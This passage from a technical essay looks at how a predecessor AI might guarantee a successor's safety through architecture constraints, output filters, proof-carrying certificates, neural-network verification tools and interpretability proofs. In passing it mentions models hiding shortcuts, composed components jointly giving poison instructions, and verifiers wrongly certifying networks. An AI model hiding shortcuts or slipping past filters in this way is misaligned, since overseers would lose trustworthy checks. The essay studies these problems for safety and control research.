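| sharpness (the greatest curvature of the loss) | rises during training to about 2/η, then stays near it | good account of why it stops rising, partial account of why it rises |
| last hidden layer of a classifier | each class forms a tight cluster, and the clusters' centres are equally far apart | explained for a common loss with a small penalty on large weights |
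| step size and batch size | doubling both and halving the number of steps changes training little | follows from a model of training as a random process |

The one-weight network from the beginning shows where 2/η comes from. Its loss, (2w − 6)², has a curvature of 8 everywhere. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 0.6, so w converges to 3. If η is raised to 0.3, each step multiplies the distance by −1.4, so w jumps back and forth across 3 and gets further away every time. The switch from converging to diverging happens at η = 0.25, where the curvature equals 2/η. In a large network the curvature varies with the weights, and the oscillations that begin near this limit push the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

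These are real predictions, and Simon and colleagues hope the theory will eventually give AI safety a rigorous foundation. But they describe its targets as coarse statistics over many weights and examples, and they favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. Predicting aggregates is sometimes enough for safety. An engineer can design a boiler from the gas laws without tracking individual molecules, because boilers burst from pressure, which is an aggregate. None of the quantities in the table determines a successor's honesty in the way pressure determines whether a boiler bursts. For example, two models could have the same loss on new text but differ in how often they hide a shortcut.

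The volume hypothesis bears more directly on which behaviour training selects. Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and the hypothesis is that training favours behaviours that occupy a larger volume of the space of possible weights. In the strongest version, only the loss and this volume matter. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that version is probably false for real networks, but they endorse a weaker one that compares whole regions of low loss. They also found that networks that overfitted their training data and did badly on new data occupied smaller regions.

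If the weaker version holds, a predecessor could in principle calculate the odds that a recipe yields one kind of successor rather than another. The volumes involved are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance that randomly chosen starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. The odds would depend only on the ratios between volumes. However, their method measures the region around a network that already exists, so a predecessor could use it to compare two successors it had trained, but not to rule out one it had never seen.

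## What can be guaranteed by the choice of architecture

A predecessor that trains its successor can't tell in advance which weights training will produce, but it can choose the architecture. Some architectures give a network a certain property whatever its weights are. For example, if a network's last step is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), its output lies between 0 and 1 for every z, and therefore for every setting of the weights. A predecessor that picks such an architecture guarantees the property as firmly as a programmer could, whatever the training data and random seed.

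### Two properties that survive any training

A more useful property is a limit on how sharply the output responds to the input. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

where the double bars stand for length. If L is 1, changing the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks with this property. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights, adds constants and applies ReLU. Adding constants leaves distances unchanged, and ReLU never increases them. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz if the norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen anything, is at most 1. The limits of successive layers multiply, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

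To make this hold for every setting of the weights, the developer lets training adjust some free numbers and computes W from them with a formula that can only give suitable matrices. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, W could turn the pair (x, y) into

(x cos a − y sin a, x sin a + y cos a)

which is a rotation through the angle a. Gradient descent may choose any a, and the layer will still preserve distances.

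In a classifier, the limit gives each input a certificate that sufficiently small changes will not alter the answer. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores a photograph 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", with every other class lower. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times the change in the input, so no change smaller than 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, can alter the answer. This calculation takes one run of the network, whereas exact checking of ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete. The certificate does not guarantee that the photograph was classified correctly.

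*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) studies monotone networks, whose output never falls when an input rises. The usual method is to allow only non-negative weights and activation functions (the nonlinear steps, such as ReLU) that never decrease. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x + y − 1). Raising x or y can't lower 2x + y − 1, so it can't lower the result. The next layer's inputs therefore stay the same or rise, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output. To keep a weight non-negative, the developer can let gradient descent adjust a number v freely and use v² as the weight.

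Such properties can make a test far more informative. Suppose a trained network turns the heater on when its output is above zero, and its architecture guarantees that the output never rises as the room gets warmer. A monotone network that receives the negated temperature as input has this property. The predecessor runs the network once, at 18 °C. If the output is zero or below, the heater stays off at 18 °C and at every higher temperature, so the earlier proof that the room never reaches 24 °C applies. The same method works for Agarwal's systems with a single number θ, which output 1 when x is greater than θ. Their output never falls as x rises, so a test at x = 0.05 is enough to approve every aligned system except the one with θ exactly 0.05.

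A limit on sensitivity helps less, because the number of test points grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Suppose a controller is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most 1 per degree. If it outputs −0.3 or less at readings 0.1 degrees apart, its output can't exceed −0.25 in between, so 221 tests cover the range from 18 °C to 40 °C. With ten such measurements instead of one, a grid with the same spacing has about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> points.

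These arguments work only if the constraint is strict. Some developers instead add a penalty to the loss for violating the constraint. Brau and colleagues note that such a penalty moves the weights towards the permitted set but does not guarantee that they reach it. Sartor and colleagues add that penalties for non-monotone behaviour usually apply only at the training examples, so the network may be non-monotone elsewhere.

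The theorems also assume exact arithmetic and correct code. A common method of calculating a matrix's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and produces certificates that cover larger changes than they should. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier with exploitable flaws that certified a network as stable on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although changes within the stated limit could fool the network.

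### What the constraints cost

*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) shows that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. This excludes many increasing functions as well as all non-monotone ones. For example, √x increases with x, but its slope falls. On inputs between 0 and 1, every such network differs from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere, however large the network is. The best approximation it can compute is the straight line x + 1/8.

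Sartor and colleagues get round this by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, which leaves negative numbers unchanged and replaces positive ones with zero. Four layers are then enough to approximate any monotone function, but the network may have to be very large. Mikulincer and Reichman describe a monotone function that an ordinary network of threshold units (which output only 0 or 1) can approximate with a number of units polynomial in the number of inputs. If the weights must be non-negative, the number of units grows exponentially. In the ordinary network, the outputs of some parts may fall when their inputs rise, as long as other parts compensate. Requiring every part of a network to have a property can therefore take far more units than requiring it only of the whole network.

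A formal limit on a classifier's sensitivity is easy to achieve by itself. Dividing all of the classifier's scores by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times less sensitive without changing its answers. But this also shrinks the gaps between the scores by the same factor, so the certificates are no better than before. It is harder to train a network to have both a low limit and large gaps, and *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the limit at 1 often prevents this.

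In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, with extra computer-generated training images, their best network reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at ε = 0.141. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the figures were 57.0% and 41.2%. They fell to 41.0% and 22.4% for a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 1. Unconstrained networks passed 85% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet years ago, but Hu and colleagues' results were still improving as the networks grew, so the gap may narrow.

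Language models pose a harder problem because the attention layers in transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying a number by itself shows the effect: moving x from 100 to 100.1 moves x² by about 20, and the jump grows with x, so no fixed limit holds. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, rescaled attention and limited the weights so that a bound exists. They then trained models with 145 million weights to predict the next token of internet text:

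| Guaranteed limit on sensitivity | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10<sup>110</sup> | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10<sup>264</sup> | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A limit of 10<sup>264</sup> is useless as a guarantee, since it allows an input change of 0.1 to move the output by as much as 10<sup>263</sup>. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the true sensitivity is much lower. The largest number they saw inside that model, over 393,000 tokens, was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A better method of calculating the limit might therefore give a meaningful guarantee for the same model. On the easier task of imitating Shakespeare, a small transformer with a limit below 2 did better than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have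 been carefully tuned.

It is also doubtful that low sensitivity is the right property for text. Brau and colleagues mention certificates that count edits to the input instead of measuring distance. "Delete the files" and "Do not delete the files" are a couple of edits apart, but a good assistant should treat them very differently.

### Composing systems from proved operations

In 2024, Melo and colleagues proposed assembling AI systems from operations already proved aligned. They also required that every system be certain to halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) expanded the argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*). They assume that someone has supplied a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable.

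The halting requirement is easy to meet. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and so does a chain of such networks. A loop can destroy the guarantee, for instance if a chatbot stops only when it happens to produce an end-of-text token, but a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores it. Melo and colleagues also suggest rewarding the system according to

U = R(s) − C(t)

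where R(s) is the reward for reaching the state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter. It gives a system that maximises U a reason to stop, but a trained network may not maximise what its trainers rewarded. The counter works for every setting of the weights.

Melo and colleagues infer that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties, including alignment, become decidable. That is true only if its inputs are also limited. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs some other program for n steps, and does harm if the other program has halted by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever does harm would require solving the halting problem. If inputs have a fixed length, as in the networks Melo and colleagues start from, a checker can try them all. They suggest about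 2<sup>80</sup> as a tractable scale for such limits, but even an input of ten characters has 2<sup>80</sup> possible values. They acknowledge that a system guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned, even though its alignment is decidable.

Composition preserves some properties but not others. Composing two monotone functions gives another monotone function. But the function x + 1 changes its input by at most 1, while applying it twice changes the input by 2. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, and Newhouse and colleagues point out that this can double the sensitivity at every layer, even if each layer is 1-Lipschitz. After 20 layers, the bound on sensitivity would exceed a million. They instead take a weighted average of each layer's input and output, which keeps the bound at 1 as long as every layer is 1-Lipschitz.

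Acceptable conduct seems more like the x + 1 example. One component might split a question into parts, another answer each part, and a third combine the answers. Each step could satisfy the judge even if the system as a whole explained how to make a poison. Melo and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that a judge defined for one output of a language model gives no guarantee about an agent that calls the model in a loop. A proof by composition needs a property that each operation preserves, like the sorted order in the insertion routine.

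It is also unclear where learned operations with proved properties would come from. Ordinary layers are proved to halt, but nobody has proved that a layer is honest. Melo and colleagues report no experiments and leave the composition of aligned language models to future work. The infinite set of systems they describe need not contain any useful ones, since programs that print one harmless sentence any number of times also form an infinite set.

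### A written filter around a learned controller

Melo and colleagues also describe a construction that requires no proofs about its learned parts. Let M be any trained model that halts and J the judge. The combined system runs M on the input i and then applies J to the output M(i). It returns M(i) if J accepts it, and otherwise returns a substitute that J is known to accept. Either way the final output satisfies J, so the guarantee holds for every setting of M's weights. The shield that passed "on" to the heater only below 18 °C works this way, with "off" as the substitute.

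A filter can leave the network more freedom than that shield did. A minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 2 °C, so a filter that permits "on" below 22 °C still keeps the room below 24 °C. Between 18 °C and 22 °C, the network can heat or not, depending on what it has learned about the people in the room. The filter must look ahead, because one that permitted "on" whenever the room was below 24 °C could let it overheat within the next minute.

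The heater is an easy case because "off" is always a safe substitute. A car at motorway speed has no such option, because stopping suddenly may be worse than what the network proposed. The designer then has to prove that the filter overrides the network early enough for some safe manoeuvre to remain.

Melo and colleagues see defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, a system that uses trained models to detect and block harmful text. If the judge J is trained, every output still provably satisfies J, but J has mistakes that nobody has listed. The guarantee is supposed to cover the worst possible weights in M, including weights that produce outputs J wrongly accepts.

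### Networks built to be read

A predecessor can also choose an architecture that makes the trained network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 small tasks involving Python code, they then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do the task. These parts, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

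One circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. An early unit detects opening quotation marks, another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks, and attention carries that value to the place where the string ends. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Because they predicted this unexpected mistake from their explanation of the circuit, the result is good evidence that they understood it.

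The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers think these models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling up as unsolved problems.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active units instead of the number of weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 units in the main part of each layer, and only the eight most active pass on a value for each token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what activates a unit and then use the description to predict whether the unit would be active in new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an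 ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the ordinary one, a much smaller penalty than for sparse weights, but the experiment used a tiny model and very simple text.

Even a sparse network is mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short rules describing when each of many individual weights matters. They tested each rule by switching the weight off wherever the rule did not apply, and then only where it applied. On new text, the rules held up reliably for about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

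Discrete networks face a related limit. A unit that takes three yes-or-no values and outputs yes or no has only eight cases, so anyone can write down exactly what it does. But deciding whether a large circuit of such units ever outputs "yes" is NP-complete. Readable parts help a predecessor look for an argument about the whole network, but they do not ensure that it will find one. The architecture does not guarantee readability either, because it fixes the number of non-zero weights while training determines what they do.

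### Can these properties be more than simple?

The choice of architecture can guarantee that certain things will never happen, but any competence has to come from training. A property guaranteed by the architecture holds for every setting of the weights, including the random weights that a network has before training, and a network with random weights doesn't recognise faces or give good advice.

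That still allows some demanding properties. Suppose a network proposes mathematical proofs, and a written checker discards the incorrect ones. Whatever the network's weights are, the system never outputs an incorrect proof, although with an untrained network it would probably output nothing. The guarantee doesn't restrict how the network finds its proofs. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a conclusion much like Agarwal's trilemma even for systems that run on finite hardware, but it doesn't apply to the proof system, because the checker only has to test one output at a time and nobody has to certify the network.

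The plausibility of premise 4, that the provable class contains successors worth building, therefore depends on where the guarantee comes from. Designers can put a filter around the most capable network available, so the premise is plausible for work whose results a written program can check. But nobody knows how to write a program that would recognise every harmful output from a successor that advises people or manages a laboratory. If the guarantee has to come from the layers themselves, the evidence so far is discouraging, especially for language, because a model that gets about half as many tokens right as an ordinary one is a poor replacement for its predecessor.

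## Checking a finished network with a certificate

A predecessor could also leave the architecture and training procedure unrestricted, let gradient descent find the weights, and then require a proof about the finished network. This proof would be a certificate, which is evidence that comes with a system and that a much simpler program can check.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement for ordinary programs in the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee) describes a scheme for an operating system kernel that receives machine code from an untrusted source. The kernel has a published safety policy, and anyone who submits a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the theory behind the method.

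The policy lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, such as which memory addresses a program may read. It also specifies what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it finishes. A mechanical procedure computes a logical formula from the policy and the code, and a theorem guarantees that the program obeys the policy if the formula has a proof. The producer searches for a proof and sends it with the code. The receiver recomputes the formula, checks that the proof establishes it, and can then run the program at full speed without further checks.

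One of Necula's examples is a short machine-code routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The producer has to state an invariant for the routine's loop, which is a condition that holds at the start of every pass. Here, one register must hold a valid list and another a whole number. To prove the formula, the producer must show that the invariant holds when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the promised kind of result at the end. Finding invariants is very difficult in general, and Necula doubted that this way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. Checking a proof is far easier. A simple version of Necula's checker takes a couple of pages of code, and the receiver has to trust little besides the checker and the policy.

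The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program, or how. A digital signature would show where the program came from, but trusted people can still write faulty programs. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Producers also have a lot of freedom in how they write the program. Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Filters in hand-tuned machine code, with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a restricted language that the kernel had to interpret.

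This approach seems well suited to learned successors. Nobody can give reasons for the individual weights of a trained network, but checking a proof doesn't require them. The predecessor can use any amount of computation to find a proof, or leave the search to an untrusted system, even the successor itself. People could then check the result with a program small enough to read. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a computer can always determine whether a given text is a valid proof, even when no algorithm can determine whether a proof exists. But someone still has to find a proof, and the policy still has to express what people want from the successor.

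### Bounding a small network by hand

Programs that search for proofs about networks usually start by calculating limits on the output. Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval bounds give a range for each step. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The calculation allows both ReLUs to reach 1 together, although the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

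We can fix this by splitting the input range at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so the second ReLU gives 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so these two short calculations prove that y never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Linear bounds like these are tighter than intervals because they keep track of how each quantity depends on the input.

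They don't always suffice, though. The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

never exceeds 0.5 on the same inputs. To bound it from above, we need a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. The line a(x − 0.5) is never above the second ReLU for any slope a between 0 and 1. The best choice is a = 0.5, which gives y ≤ 0.75, so we can't yet prove that y stays below 0.6. After a split at 0, both ReLUs are off in the left half, and y is 0. In the right half the first ReLU equals x, and with a = 1 the bound is x − (x − 0.5), or exactly 0.5.

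Tools for large networks automate these steps:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for a region of inputs. If they prove the property, the region is finished.
2. If they don't, look for an input in the region that violates the property. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. Otherwise split the region, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off" as separate cases, and go back to step 1 for each part.

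Computer scientists call this branch and bound. It ends when every part has a proof, when a counterexample appears or when time runs out. Splitting on every ReLU would eventually settle any question of this kind, because linear programming can solve what is left. But each round of splitting can double the number of parts, so the work can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

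Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, but it can still be hard. A certificate for the second network could be the instruction "split at 0, and use the slope 1 on the right". A checker would only have to repeat the two calculations, without searching for the split or the slope. For a harder property, the certificate might list millions of parts, and the checker would have to go through them all. A single counterexample is enough to show that a property fails, but a proof that it holds may have to be extremely long. Short proofs for all true properties of ReLU networks exist only if the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

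### The verification competition

Developers of such tools have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers seven ranked tools, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Fewer than half of the participants had voted to include the extended benchmarks in the main ranking. Each test, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for proving a true property or finding a counterexample to a false one, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Time limits were short, at 20 seconds for each property of a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for several image benchmarks and 480 seconds for traffic signs.

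The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to slopes like a in the example above, which it tunes by a gradient method. The β refers to a technique for including the on and off cases in the bound calculation.

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95.4%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That share is flattering, because 1,080 of the instances concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each, and α,β-CROWN settled them all. Without them the share was 92.3%. On the other hand, the designers of some image benchmarks had removed properties that a basic method could prove, so the score doesn't show how often a tool would succeed on ordinary photographs either.

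The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | What the properties require | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | the advice meets given conditions throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | a car in the generated image appears at about the requested distance | 21 of 21 |
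| sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| small-photograph classifier (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | slight changes to a photograph don't change its class | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one or more pixels don't change the class | 18 of 18 |
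| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | slight changes to a photograph don't change its class | 125 of 200 |

Other benchmarks concerned malware detection, database indexes, power grids and the remaining life of aircraft parts. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark uses the networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, when 41 proofs about one property took about 110 hours. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 of its properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Hardware had also improved, but the gain over eight years is still large.

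The field grew considerably the following year. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools on 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, or 93.8% (90.9% without the sentence classifiers). A lower share than the previous year's doesn't mean the tool got worse, because the organisers had added or promoted difficult benchmarks.

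Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 instances and lost no points for wrong answers. An AI system can therefore already write a network-checking tool close to the best available, which supports the hope that an AI predecessor could do much of the verification itself.

### Verdicts without proofs

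For a false property, these tools already provide the kind of evidence that Necula wanted. The organisers require a counterexample and run the network on it to check whether the property fails. For a true property, they get only the tool's verdict. The receiver then has to trust the whole tool, often including fast, rounded arithmetic on a graphics processor, instead of a proof checker a couple of pages long.

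That trust is sometimes misplaced. A 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50, but CORA classified 18 of the properties as true and NeuralSAT classified 12 as true. On a modified version in 2026, α,β-CROWN also gave a wrong answer.

Rounding can make it unclear which tool is wrong. On a 2025 benchmark of 200 properties, the tool NNV declared 190 true, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV lost no points when a counterexample had to work exactly on the organisers' computers, but lost points for 19 answers when they allowed an error of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. The rules for 2026 dealt with some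 of these cases, but a proof about exact arithmetic may still not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a verdict is right unless it comes with a proof. In 2026, a tool called ACT declared all 200 properties of the small vision transformers true, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's result might be a real advance, but the organisers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The transformer benchmark is also poor at exposing mistakes, because its designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples.

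Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, and several groups are working on them. Without them, a predecessor that relied on these tools would be trusting a large program to make no mistakes, and it could no longer safely keep retraining until a candidate passed.

### Controllers with Lyapunov and barrier functions

The properties so far concern one run of a network, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Engineers can use a function that summarises the system's state to extend a one-step proof to an unlimited number of steps.

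A barrier function B shows that the system never reaches an unsafe state. It must be negative at every starting state and zero or more at every unsafe state, and no single step may take the system from a negative value to zero or more. By induction, B then stays negative forever.

Suppose a trained network controls the heater, and a verifier has proved that it never outputs "on" at 21 °C or above. Let B(T) = T − 23, where T is the temperature. The room starts below 18 °C, so B starts negative, and B is at least 1 at 24 °C or above. If the room is below 21 °C, a minute of heating leaves it below 23 °C. If it is between 21 °C and 23 °C, the heater is off and the temperature doesn't rise. B therefore stays negative, and the room never reaches 24 °C. The function T − 22 would fail the check, since heating a room at 20.9 °C could take it to 22.9 °C. A bad choice of B can prevent a safe controller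 from being approved, but it can't cause an unsafe one to be approved.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, much as 2x + y fell in the proof that a loop terminates. Under mild conditions, every run that starts in a region where V is below some limit stays there and approaches the target.

Developers may not know a suitable function for a complicated system, so they train a second network to act as B or V. This is an example of Necula's division of labour, because the function can come from an opaque search as long as someone checks its conditions for every state in the region. To check them, developers combine the controller, a model of the system's motion and the learned function into one network. The condition on a single step then becomes an ordinary question about that network's output.

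VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. One concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe the drone's state, and the networks have 275 weights. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 properties, and 68 were true. The other benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Its properties require that the safe set contain no forbidden state and that the system never leave that set. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, and half were false.

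These proofs cover every state in a region, not just small changes around examples, and they hold for runs of any length. But they depend on the model of motion. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so the proof applies to a real drone only if someone can bound the approximation error. Nobody has a comparable model of how the surroundings respond to a successor that deals with people.

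### How far away is a frontier model?

Size is the most obvious difference between these networks and a leading language model. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights would have about 7,000 times as many. Size alone would not rule out a basic interval calculation, which takes only about twice as much work as running the network. A more serious problem is that errors in the bounds can grow from layer to layer.

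Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45°. Rotation doesn't make the pair longer as a vector, but if both numbers lie between −1 and 1, interval bounds put each number in the next pair between −1.41 and 1.41. After 20 layers, the calculated ranges are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds handle rotations exactly, but they lose precision at every ReLU that might be either on or off. Splitting the problem into more cases can make up for this, but the computation required rises quickly unless someone finds a proof that uses an explanation of what the layers do together.

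The number of weights is still a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every property of the image classifier with 138 million weights, but only about three fifths of those for transformers with fewer than 80,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy transformer properties. But attention makes bounds harder to calculate, and language models use it in every layer. The transformers in the benchmark had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of photographs correctly.

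The effect of extra weights also varies within one type of network. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen contributed image classifiers that had undergone certified training and tested each on 10,000 properties, allowing 1,000 seconds for each property. Widening one network raised the share of time-outs from 6.6% to 14.3%, while widening another made no difference.

The size of the input region is a greater obstacle, because a predecessor needs a statement about every input that its successor might receive. In the competition, a region either has very few dimensions or is very small. The proofs about aircraft and drones cover wide ranges of five or six numbers. The transformer proofs cover 3,072 numbers, but each may vary by only 1/255 of its full range in either direction. Such a region contains at most about one part in 10<sup>6,468</sup> of all possible images, so proofs about thousands of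 photographs would still leave almost all images uncovered.

For the sentence classifiers, it is hard even to decide which region to check. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each question and a set of automatically generated paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but other paraphrases may lie outside it. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

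More computation and better algorithms may help with the size of the network and the input regions, but not with the kind of property that can be checked. Nearly all the properties in the competition say that if the input lies within certain limits, the output does too. Properties of this form can express "the class doesn't change" or "the advice isn't a sharp left turn", but not "the answer is honest", because no known formula over a model's inputs and outputs picks out the honest answers.

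In 2026 the competition adopted a more expressive format, which allows nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks. A predecessor could use it to specify, without defining good conduct, that the successor's outputs must stay within a small distance of its own on every input in some region. This would be useful for checking a faster or compressed copy. But a more capable successor must sometimes give different answers, and the predecessor would then need another way to specify which differences are acceptable.

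## Recovering the structure of a trained network

The tools in the verification competition start from a network's weights and make little use of what the network has learned. Someone who proves things about an engineered program can also use the stated purpose of each part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover something similar for trained networks by reverse-engineering the computation that the weights carry out. If they could do this well enough to base proofs on it, a predecessor could train its successor first and work out the reasons afterwards.

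### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

The first proofs of this kind concern a very simple task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The transformers each have a single attention layer and differ only in their random seed. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of the possible inputs.

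Attention gives each of the four numbers a share of influence over the output, with the shares adding up to 1. Gross and colleagues found that a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller, and that its position hardly matters. The layer copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 41. Even when 41 appears with three 40s, it gets about 53%.

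This explanation is only approximately true of the weights, so it isn't a proof. Gross and colleagues therefore wrote 102 procedures, each of which takes the weights of such a model and calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy. They proved by hand that the bound holds for any weights. For a particular model, the rest of the proof is a record of the calculation, so a procedure with fewer operations gives a shorter proof.

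| Procedure | Operations (roughly) | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| sub-cubic, with a careful treatment of sums | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| sub-cubic, with a crude treatment of sums | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

Trying all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the model works. The cubic procedure relies on the fact that attention only takes averages, so two different smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than copies of the worse one would. The procedure therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last (which the model treats differently because it gives its answer at that position) and one other.

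There are at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, ways to choose these three numbers, however long the input is. If the model had to find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 10<sup>36</sup> runs, which is impossible in practice. The cubic procedure, which relies on an explanation of how the model works, would take only about 25 times as many operations as for four numbers, so the check would still be easy.

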